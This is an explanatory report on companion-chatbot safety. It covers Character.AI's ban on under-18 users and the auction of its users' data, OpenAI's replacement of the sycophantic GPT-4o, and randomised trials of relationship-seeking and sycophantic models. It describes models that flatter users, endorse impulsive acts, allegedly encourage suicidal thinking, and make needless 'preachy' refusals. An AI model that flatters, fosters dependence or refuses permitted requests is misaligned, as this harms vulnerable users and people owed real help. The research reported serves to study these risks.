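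The company carried out its plan. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, states that from 25 November 2025 users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with the characters but could still use the other features. In November 2026, state officials counted more than 21 million US accounts on the platform, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to minors. These figures don't show whether the ban worked, because a teenager might keep an account for Stories, and a fifteen-year-old who gave a false birth date is counted as an adult.

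Account records also cannot show how many teenagers switched to another company's chatbot. Many would have found it easy to switch. In polling by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that assesses technology for children, nearly three-quarters of teenagers said they had used an AI chatbot, and about half said they used one regularly.

Researchers could measure the age limit's effects by comparing users just under 18, who lost open-ended chat on 25 November 2025, with users a few months older, who kept it. The two groups are alike in most other respects, so if loneliness, self-harm or the use of rival chatbots changed only in the younger group, the ban would be the most likely cause. False ages would make the comparison less accurate, but it would still be more informative than counting accounts.

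### Losing a companion

Before the ban took effect, clinicians and child-safety advocates warned that it could itself hurt people. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that teenagers might feel as if their best friend or boyfriend had just died, and that some suicidal behaviour had followed the abrupt loss of a companion. She asked California's public health department to tell parents to watch their children closely in the following weeks.

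Setzer's history is part of the reason for concern. His mother took away his phone to punish him for misbehaving at school, and he became despondent. After his death, she came to see his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

One case, as a bereaved parent later interpreted it, cannot show how common such reactions are, and Halpern's warning was a prediction. It was still worth acting on because so many teenagers were involved. If one in a thousand of two million minors had a serious reaction, 2,000 teenagers would be in danger within the same few weeks.

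Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told KQED that the falling time limit was better than a sudden stop, but that a slower reduction would have been safer. Torney also wanted the company to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians and to teach parents how to recognise dependence. The company replied that it had consulted experts in teenage online safety, announced the change widely, and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

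Most of those measures are at the bottom of the hierarchy. A list of resources helps only a teenager who opens it while grieving, and a parent can watch for distress only if they know the teenager had a chatbot companion. Torney said many parents did not know their children used chatbots. Elimination is supposed to protect people without requiring them to act at the moment of danger, but here the company created a new moment of danger and left teenagers and parents to manage it.

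Users may grieve the loss of a chatbot character, a problem with no close equivalent in industrial safety. It may therefore make sense to treat new and existing users separately. A company can refuse new under-18 users at once with little risk of withdrawal, since they haven't formed an attachment. Teenagers who have talked to the same character for months may need a person to talk to and a longer reduction, even though that prolongs their exposure to the chatbot.

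### The bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a US court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

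The company did not mention the ban in any of these explanations, so they are no basis for blaming the bankruptcy on it. The ban may have cost the company some revenue, but teenagers were a small share of its users.

The company then put almost everything it owned up for sale, including its AI models and its users' conversations. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which its founders had registered in Delaware the day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million in cash for the platform. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the bidder's backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm whose name came out only after the company had tried to keep it confidential.

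The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) explains why the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. The proposed terms would release the buyer from Character.AI's privacy promises and let it ignore users' requests to erase their data and resell that data. The conversations included sexual role-play with children and confessions about self-harm and eating disorders to characters posing as therapists. They came with users' internet addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A company needs some record of this kind to protect people in danger, but an unrestricted buyer could use it as a list of the most vulnerable users.

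The attorneys general also argued that the platform itself could not be transferred without the safeguards required by state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws, in a passage quoted in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the court had by then ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale.

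The auction took place on 1 December 2026. Character.AI announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology for $20 million. The News International reports that the licence excludes the consumer app and users' chat histories.

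Character.AI also said that no accounts of users under 18, or data linked to them, would go to the buyer. If kept, this promise would meet one of the states' main demands, which they had made before the company's statement. As of 5 December the sale is not final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

### What one company's ban is worth after a sale

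A factory that stops using a dangerous machine removes the hazard from its own floor, but if it sells the machine, workers elsewhere may face the same hazard. Character.AI's ban restricted who could use its models but left them just as able to hold an open-ended conversation with a fifteen-year-old, so another owner could reverse the ban without building anything new.

Character.AI said in its auction announcement that the buyer was committed to maintaining the company's safety and privacy standards, but it did not mention the ban. The exclusion of minors' accounts covers only people who have already registered, so it does not settle what happens when a fourteen-year-old signs up in January. Like the ban, the exclusion does not cover teenagers who registered as adults, and their chats would go to the buyer. Users who have turned 18 since writing their messages raise a similar problem. The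 attorneys general had asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, a broader category than the accounts of current minors.

Even if all of those chats were left out of the sale, the models might still retain information from them. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions. Jones argues that deleting a conversation does not prove that a model trained on it no longer contains it, since people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude any models trained on sensitive data from the sale, and cited cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy such models. In 2022, for example, the FTC ordered WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy specified children's data and any algorithms they had built with personal information from children under 13.

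Destroying a model would be a fuller form of elimination, equivalent to scrapping the machine. It would protect privacy considerably, because no other company's model was trained on what these children confided. It would probably improve safety much less, since many other models can play an affectionate character just as well.

A voluntary ban can therefore protect the company's own young users as long as the company keeps it, but it does not bind the next owner or a competitor. A legal duty on whoever operates a companion chatbot would survive a change of owner, so the attorneys general's argument about the platform may matter more for future users than their argument about the data.

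### Recalls, blanket bans and what children lose

In her Brookings paper, law professor Gaia Bernstein compares bans on companion chatbots to product recalls. On that view, a company must show that its chatbot is safe before children can use it again, instead of parents and regulators having to show that it harms children before anyone withdraws it.

A recall would also let a company restore its product after fixing it. Character.AI could have retrained its characters not to plead with users to stay, tested them, and asked to restore chat for teenagers. That testing would be harder than checking a repaired brake, which an engineer can do in an afternoon. Dependence on a character can take months to develop, and a trial that exposes teenagers to a suspected hazard for that long needs a strong justification. Unless regulators can design a test that can show a companion is safe, a recall will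 in practice be permanent.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, opposes such measures. It argues that blanket bans and age checks are ineffective and cut children off from useful tools.

Character.AI's experience gives the first of these objections some support, because the ban depended on uncertain age checks and teenagers could open a rival's app the same evening. Such a ban can still prevent harm, because some teenagers will not bother to look for a replacement, even if far more of them switch than people did after Britain changed its gas supply. A rule for the whole market would reduce switching, but it would also require age checks on many more products, adding to the burdens ITIF objects to.

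How much children lose depends on what a ban covers. A ban on every chatbot would take away help with homework, languages and programming. After Character.AI's ban, its teenage users could still use other companies' assistants, and the company kept its characters in another form. The ban removed companionship, so the case against it depends on how much good that companionship does.

Common Sense Media's assessment of Character.AI acknowledges that at least two studies suggest companions may ease loneliness, but says such claims rest on "shaky ground" and warns readers not to accept them as fact. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week experiment in which heavier users were lonelier, though loneliness may have driven their use. Both findings can be true, since an hour with Ash could make Mia feel better on a bad evening, while a year of such evenings could leave her with fewer friends.

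Teenagers value these conversations. In a Common Sense Media poll, a third said they preferred talking to a chatbot to talking to a person, and Halpern, in warning about grief, assumes that the attachment is real. But neither preference nor attachment shows that the conversations help, because people can prefer something that makes them lonelier and grieve when they lose it.

The value of a companion also depends on what a teenager would do without it. If Mia would otherwise ring her friend and make up, losing Ash may do her good. A teenager with nobody to ring could spend the same evening alone, or with a chatbot that has weaker safeguards. Average effects across all users can hide this difference, and the teenagers who would lose most from a ban may also be most at risk of dependence.

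On this evidence, eliminating chatbot companionship for minors is a defensible precaution, because the possible harms include deaths and the evidence of lasting benefit is weak. The case for it is much less settled than the case for eliminating sexual role-play with children. Trials that follow teenagers for months could change this judgment, especially if a companion helped isolated teenagers without making them more dependent on it.

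## Substitution: replacing GPT-4o, and a trial of relationship-seeking models

Substitution keeps the conversation and changes the model that produces it. Between August 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users loved for its warmth, with models it had trained to respond more safely to people in distress. Unlike Character.AI's ban, this change did not require finding out users' ages. But OpenAI changed many other things about ChatGPT in the same months, so the replacement can't show how much a model's manner matters on its own. A randomised trial in Britain tested that separately.

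### The update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, almost a year after GPT-4o was added to ChatGPT, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Training was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a set of signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each reply. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

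OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

By 28 April the company had begun restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This substitution was easy because a less sycophantic model already existed and few people had had time to grow attached to the new one. Factory workers usually complain about a noisy machine, but many users gave the hazardous model a thumbs-up, so a company that relied on their ratings would have concluded that it had improved the product.

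### Replaced, restored and withdrawn

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users protested, and the company reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the old model only for paying subscribers, so free users still had to use the substitute.

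OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". ITPro reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice.

By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted it, since most users did not pay and couldn't select it. It would also be about 800,000 people, because OpenAI's 1.2 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning made up 0.15% of users, which implies about 800 million in all.

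The withdrawal was also incomplete, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets programmers build products on its models. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate the model for themselves. Those willing to go to this trouble were probably among the most attached to it. A substitute can therefore protect the average user well and still miss some of the people with the greatest exposure.

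### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI said it was still working on emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy. It updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 with the help of more than 170 clinicians, and published results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

The headline result was that replies falling short of OpenAI's standards decreased by 65% to 80% in sensitive conversations. Those standards are the company's own descriptions of good and bad behaviour, and a reply can fall short of them without being dangerous.

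| | Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in substandard replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies to hard cases, August's GPT-5 and then October's, as graded by software | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

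The figures for real use are the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. For example, a fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both reductions of 65%, but the first leaves ten times as many poor replies. OpenAI also added other safeguards while introducing the new model, so its figure for suicide and self-harm may reflect engineering controls as well as substitution.

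The clinicians' ratings come closest to testing the substitution itself, because they compare the new model with GPT-4o. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. Their ratings are also the least favorable results for OpenAI, since about half or more of the undesired replies to hard cases remained. Even these specialists differed over what a chatbot should say, agreeing with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI had recruited them through its own network, and some members of that network also wrote ideal replies for the company.

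The software's scores make the improvement look larger, especially for psychosis and mania, but the choice of test cases is a reason to discount them. OpenAI explains in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, so an old model will naturally score poorly on them. On two established self-harm tests, the October model improved by less, from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%.

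Even with these caveats, all three kinds of evidence suggest improvement. So does an outside test by Transluce, an AI research organisation. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants that several companies released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggled when suicide came up in fiction or role-play. That weakness matters most for role-play companions like Mia's Ash.

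### Raine v. OpenAI and the problem of long conversations

Adam Raine was the 16-year-old whose death Ziosi and colleagues cite. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that over months of conversations ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected signs of danger but never ended the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports this response without naming the case. A California court has since coordinated mental health cases against the company into a single proceeding, and OpenAI expects the families' lawyers to file more.

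Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still fail at other times in the same months. The dispute matters for testing a substitute, because a model that answers one alarming message well may respond less well after hundreds of messages, when it is also responding to the conversation's tone and history. Substitution ranks high partly because it should change every reply, but if the trained behaviour weakens as a conversation grows, the people with the most exposure get the least protection.

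OpenAI has acknowledged this problem. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It has since developed a more demanding test in which a second program plays a distressed user and adapts to the model's replies. Graders check every reply, not only the last.

Scores on this newer test have not risen steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores for the models that became ChatGPT's default in August 2026. On self-harm, 90.1% of replies from one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with the company's policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. In a simulated conversation with 50 replies, that is a rise from one or two violations to about five. OpenAI designed these conversations to be difficult and ran them without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so violations are much rarer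 in ordinary use.

The company released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway, because unsafe replies had not increased when it tried the model with real users. After the sycophantic update of 2025, it had promised to let indirect measurements block a release even when trials with users looked good. The 2026 decision differed somewhat from the 2025 one, since the later trial counted unsafe replies as well as measuring whether people liked the model. Still, real crises are rare, and a short trial could easily miss a small rise in failures during long conversations.

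More recent models show gains on some tests and no clear change on others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where the danger emerges only from the whole exchange. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two cheaper models, did about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts in the simulations with a distressed user. By 17 November 2026, OpenAI had published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for another generation. ChatGPT's users get a new substitute every few months, and each one needs testing again, whereas a factory that buys a quieter machine may keep it for twenty years.

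A new model can also improve on one hazard while getting worse on another. When OpenAI tested a new voice model on difficult cases, its self-harm score rose from 0.89 to 0.96, but its emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. A company that reported only the self-harm score would have shown the improvement but not the decline.

### A dial for relationship-seeking

These product figures measure how often models respond badly, but not how the conversations affect users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured those effects directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers, many of them at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave participants versions of one model that differed only in how relationship-seeking the model was.

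To make these versions they used a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is one more list that researchers add to those numbers while the model is running. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. A single number, written λ (lambda), then set the strength:

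new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal. If a user says she is going to bed, the model at +1 might reply that it loved their evening and will miss her, while at −1 it might only confirm that the conversation is over. The researchers used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

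Written instructions could also have made the model friendly or distant, but users can talk a model out of them. In simulated conversations where users asked for a different manner, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. Steering is harder for the user to modify, which resembles NIOSH's requirement for a good control.

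Turning up the dial for relationship-seeking also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the researchers used in the trial. Some of the effects on participants may therefore come from flattery and agreement rather than from simulated affection.

### Four weeks with a friendlier or colder model

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population by age, sex and race. Each participant was to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic of conversation and the model's memory. Half of the participants discussed their emotions and personal lives, while the others debated UK policy, and half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. A further 1,506 people had one session with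 the model and answered questions again about a month later.

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to four points, because participants found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

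Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt that their conversations were over. This "separation distress" was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones, and it rose faster over the month. Reliance was 2.71 points higher. This measure combined a wish to discuss problems with the model between sessions and a habit of using its information or advice. Participants who had used relationship-seeking models also scored 5.83 points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future, although a single session had no such effect a month later.

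These average differences are modest, but averages can hide a minority who react strongly. The researchers found that 23% of participants wanted the model more and more while liking it less. Psychologists associate this pattern with dependence, though it is an early warning sign and not a diagnosis. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The increase was one person in 11 when researchers compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

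Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people dislike extreme displays of feeling from software. A company that made an effusive model only moderately warm could therefore increase attachment. When the researchers scored 100 existing models in the same way, the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about +0.3, not far from the peak, and newer models were more relationship-seeking than older ones.

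After four weeks, relationship-seeking models had made no discernible difference to participants' emotional health (a combined measure of wellbeing, depression and anxiety) or to their loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm. These models slightly improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

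The trial therefore gives substitution only partial support. A more reserved model reduced attachment without measurably improving or worsening people's health. This weakens the argument that users need the warmth, but it also means the model's value depends on whether attachment leads to harm later on, or in more vulnerable people. Participants were adults from the general population, and their 20 conversations totalled roughly two or three hours, whereas Mia talked to Ash for three hours in one evening.

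### What a new model cannot change

The conversation topic had a larger effect on reliance than the model's manner did. Participants who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, about three times the effect of a relationship-seeking model. They were also more comfortable sharing personal thoughts.

| Effect on a 100-point scale | Relationship-seeking model, compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics, compared with political |
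|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Interest in AI companionship in future | +5.83 | +7.50 |

Part of the difference in reliance may come from the wording of the questions. Someone who has discussed a divorce with a chatbot has more advice to act on, and more reason to want another conversation before tomorrow, than someone who has debated transport policy, and acting on good advice is not dependence. But the wording can't easily explain why the gap between the topics widened from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth.

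Emotional conversations didn't improve people's emotional health. After a month, people who had them were very slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. A comparison with people who had only one session suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm and the policy debates did some good, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the one-session and month-long studies.

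Replacing only the model therefore limits what substitution can achieve. OpenAI can make ChatGPT less flattering, but people will still talk to it about their grief and loneliness, and some will come to rely on it because of what they discuss. Changing the format, as Character.AI did with Stories, goes further, but it also removes whatever good those conversations did. A company that wants to keep emotional conversations will need both a safer model and controls on how long and how often people have them.

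### Agreement in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested sycophancy by comparing a hazardous model with a safer one. They also found that leading models affirm users more often than people do. The 2025 version describes two randomised experiments with 1,604 participants in all, and *Science* published the research in 2026.

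In the experiment closest to real use, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of messages. The researchers set up one model to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and another to endorse them less often. People who had talked to the first, more sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point.

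In the other experiment, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that an online community had judged to be their fault, and read a single reply. Sycophancy changed ratings of being in the right by about two points and willingness to make amends by more than one point. These effects were larger than those for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. Both experiments measured intentions immediately after one exchange, so it is not known how many participants later apologised.

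The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If Ash had asked Mia what her friend might have been upset about, the two girls might have been a little more likely to talk the next day, and Mia would have had someone else to turn to.

Participants in both experiments preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated them 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Telling people that a model is sycophantic would be a warning, and they might still choose it because they prefer its replies. The safer model changed what people read, whether or not they would have chosen it.

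### Warmth and agreement tend to come together

Research on training suggests that the chatbot equivalent of natural gas, a model that comforts people without endorsing their delusions, is difficult to build. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ibrahim and colleagues trained language models to be warmer and more empathetic. The training also made the models more sycophantic, and they were particularly likely to accept a false belief when the user sounded sad. This is dangerous because people often turn to chatbots for comfort when they are sad.

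Kirk and colleagues found the same link with a different method: when they made models more relationship-seeking, the models also became more sycophantic. Because two methods produced the same side effect, it is unlikely to be an accident of one technique. One plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people who reply warmly often also agree.

A company can train against this tendency, however. OpenAI published a sample reply from its October 2025 model to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests people the user could contact. It shows that a reply can be kind without agreeing, though one chosen example doesn't show how consistently the model does this. Developers therefore need to test warmth and sycophancy together, because making a model friendlier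 for commercial reasons may unintentionally make it less safe.

### The commercial cost of a safer model

Users gave the sycophantic update good ratings, paying customers demanded GPT-4o's return, and Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to use the flattering model again. A company that substitutes a safer model therefore risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. Industrial employers face a milder version of this problem, since a quieter machine may cost more but workers seldom object to the replacement.

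OpenAI took the protest into account in its later models. It says that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers "directly shaped" the two models that followed GPT-5, including their personality. The first of them, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored lower than its predecessor on two of the safety tests that matter most here. OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable replies to hard cases fell from 98.6% to 94.5% on emotional reliance and from 94.4% to 88.3% on psychosis and mania. Unacceptable replies thus became about four times as common on the first test and twice as common on the second.

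The new personality may not have caused the decline, since the company changed other things too. GPT-5.1 still did far better than August's GPT-5, and Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.2 then scored higher on both tests. But Ibrahim and colleagues' results give reason to expect such a decline when a company makes a model warmer.

OpenAI also began letting users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. This answers the complaint that the company had imposed a colder personality on everyone. It also moves part of the control down the hierarchy, because the user now decides how relationship-seeking the model is. Someone who is dependent on ChatGPT has the strongest reason to choose the warmest setting. A company could limit this risk by keeping its safety training the same at every tone setting and publishing test results for the warmest one.

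The commercial problem may be smaller than it appears. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking models lost more than half their advantage in appeal within a month, and people found the distant ones just as helpful throughout. Companies that judge a new model by a few days of ratings will overestimate how much their users value warmth. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback, which would help correct this error.

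The trial's participants grew less fond of the relationship-seeking models but more interested in AI companionship. A subscription business, however, can profit from people who keep returning to something they enjoy less, which gives it a reason to keep the riskier model even after its appeal has faded. Voluntary substitution is therefore likely to be least dependable in products that sell companionship.

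### Coldness and abandonment

A safer model can introduce a new risk if its replies are cold. A person who has admitted to feeling hopeless may take a stiff or formulaic reply as rejection and say nothing more to anyone. OpenAI has acknowledged complaints that its models can be "overly cautious or preachy" and refuse requests unnecessarily. A test that counts only unsafe replies will miss this fault, because a curt refusal can pass. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies, and offers a test that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships.

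Kirk and colleagues found a sign of this risk at the coldest setting, −1. At the end of the month, participants could choose to say goodbye to their model, and 44% did. Of those who said goodbye to a model set at −1, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. About 400 people were assigned to each setting, so this was probably fewer than 40 people, and they reported feeling worse after the goodbye, not lasting harm. The result still suggests that the most detached model is not the safest.

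Another risk is that users lose the old model. The protest over GPT-4o was partly about convenience and partly about attachment, and the trial suggests that the attachment was predictable. Separation distress rose most in the final week, when participants knew that their daily conversations were about to end. They had used the model for only a month, while some ChatGPT users had talked to GPT-4o for more than a year. Unlike teenagers on Character.AI, ChatGPT users could keep talking to a chatbot in the same app the next day. This may have eased the loss for some, but others may have found it stranger to get replies in a different voice in a familiar conversation.

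A company can reduce both risks without keeping the hazardous model indefinitely. It can give more than 15 days' notice, change the tone in stages, and have the new model acknowledge the change when a user brings it up. For adults like the trial's participants, a slightly reserved model looks like a better substitute than a cold one. Participants grew fonder of the relationship-avoiding models over the month, and those who used the mildly reserved version, at −0.5, were no more likely than users of the warmer ones to feel bad after a goodbye. Nobody has run the same trial with teenagers or with people in a suicidal crisis, for whom a reserved reply could do more damage.

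## Engineering guards: ChatGPT for Teens

While OpenAI was replacing the model inside ChatGPT, it also added engineering guards around it. On 18 August 2026 it brought these together as ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, says teenagers get "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools and protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media,ublished an outside assessment in October 2026, also titled *ChatGPT for Teens*, which describes the product more exactly as a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, rather than a separate app or model. ChatGPT activates them for any account known or suspected to be a teenager's.

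### Which level each feature belongs to

Only some of the features announced in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) work without anyone's help, as a guard does. Parents may expect all of them to, because the announcement promised "stronger built-in safety protections".

| Feature | What it does | Level | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | Estimates whether a user is under 18 and turns on the other protections | Engineering guard | Nobody |
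| Content filtering | Reduces graphic violence, dangerous challenges, role-play and extreme beauty ideals | Engineering guard | Nobody |
| Quiet Hours | Closes ChatGPT at set times | Engineering guard, once someone sets it | A parent or the teenager, in advance |
| Under-18 behaviour rules | Change how the model talks to teenagers | Substitution | Nobody |
| Parental alerts | Tell a parent about a serious concern | Administrative control | A reviewer, then the parent |
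| Break reminders | Suggest that the teenager stop for a while | Warning | The teenager |

Age prediction doesn't protect anyone by itself, but the other features depend on it when a teenager has given a false age. The content filter is the closest to a factory guard, because it is on by default and the teenager can't switch it off, although a linked parent can. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, Quiet Hours is off by default, so it does nothing for a family that never opens the settings.

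The behaviour rules are harder to classify. They are part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and they prohibit the model from using romantic language with teenagers, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings or consciousness. They count as substitution because they aim to change the replies themselves. Although they resemble an administrative control, no person has to follow them during a conversation. The substitute may be weak if it depends on prompts, since Kirk and colleagues found that users can get a model to abandon written instructions through conversation. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* pointed out that teenagers can also set the chatbot's style to "friendly" and increase its warmth. These settings work against the rules.

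### How a message reaches a parent

Suppose Mia, the invented fifteen-year-old, had told ChatGPT instead of her companion Ash that she didn't see the point of being here any more. Her father would find out only after several steps.

1. ChatGPT has to treat her as a teenager. If she gave her real age, it does so automatically. If she registered as an adult, a model estimates her age from signals such as the topics she discusses, the hours she keeps and how long she has had the account.
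2. Software has to recognise her message as a possible sign of self-harm.
3. The model replies, ideally with a crisis referral. Mia reads this reply within seconds, whatever happens next.
4. If the software has flagged the conversation, a trained reviewer at OpenAI decides whether the concern is serious.
5. If it is, OpenAI contacts her father by email, text message or a notification on his phone. The company aims to do this within an hour.
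6. Her father has to see the alert, work out what it means and go to her.

The alert counts as an administrative control because of steps 4 to 6. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), which announced the first version, described the reviewers as "a small team". An alert includes the type of concern but not what the teenager wrote, so Mia's father would learn that she might be thinking about suicide but wouldn't learn about the quarrel with her friend.

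The alert also requires Mia and her father to have linked their accounts, which she must agree to. OpenAI warns that alerts may not work for the first few hours after linking. Mia can link to only one parent, so OpenAI would not notify her mother. She can also end the link at any time, though her father would then get a message about it.

### How small failures add up

A chain of steps protects fewer people than its weakest step, because each failure removes some of those whom the earlier steps had kept safe. The following percentages are an illustration, not estimates of OpenAI's performance. Suppose ChatGPT recognises 90% of teenagers in danger as teenagers, the software and the reviewers together pick out 75% of those, 80% of the resulting alerts arrive in time, and 70% of the parents who get one respond in a way that protects the child:

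0.90 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.378

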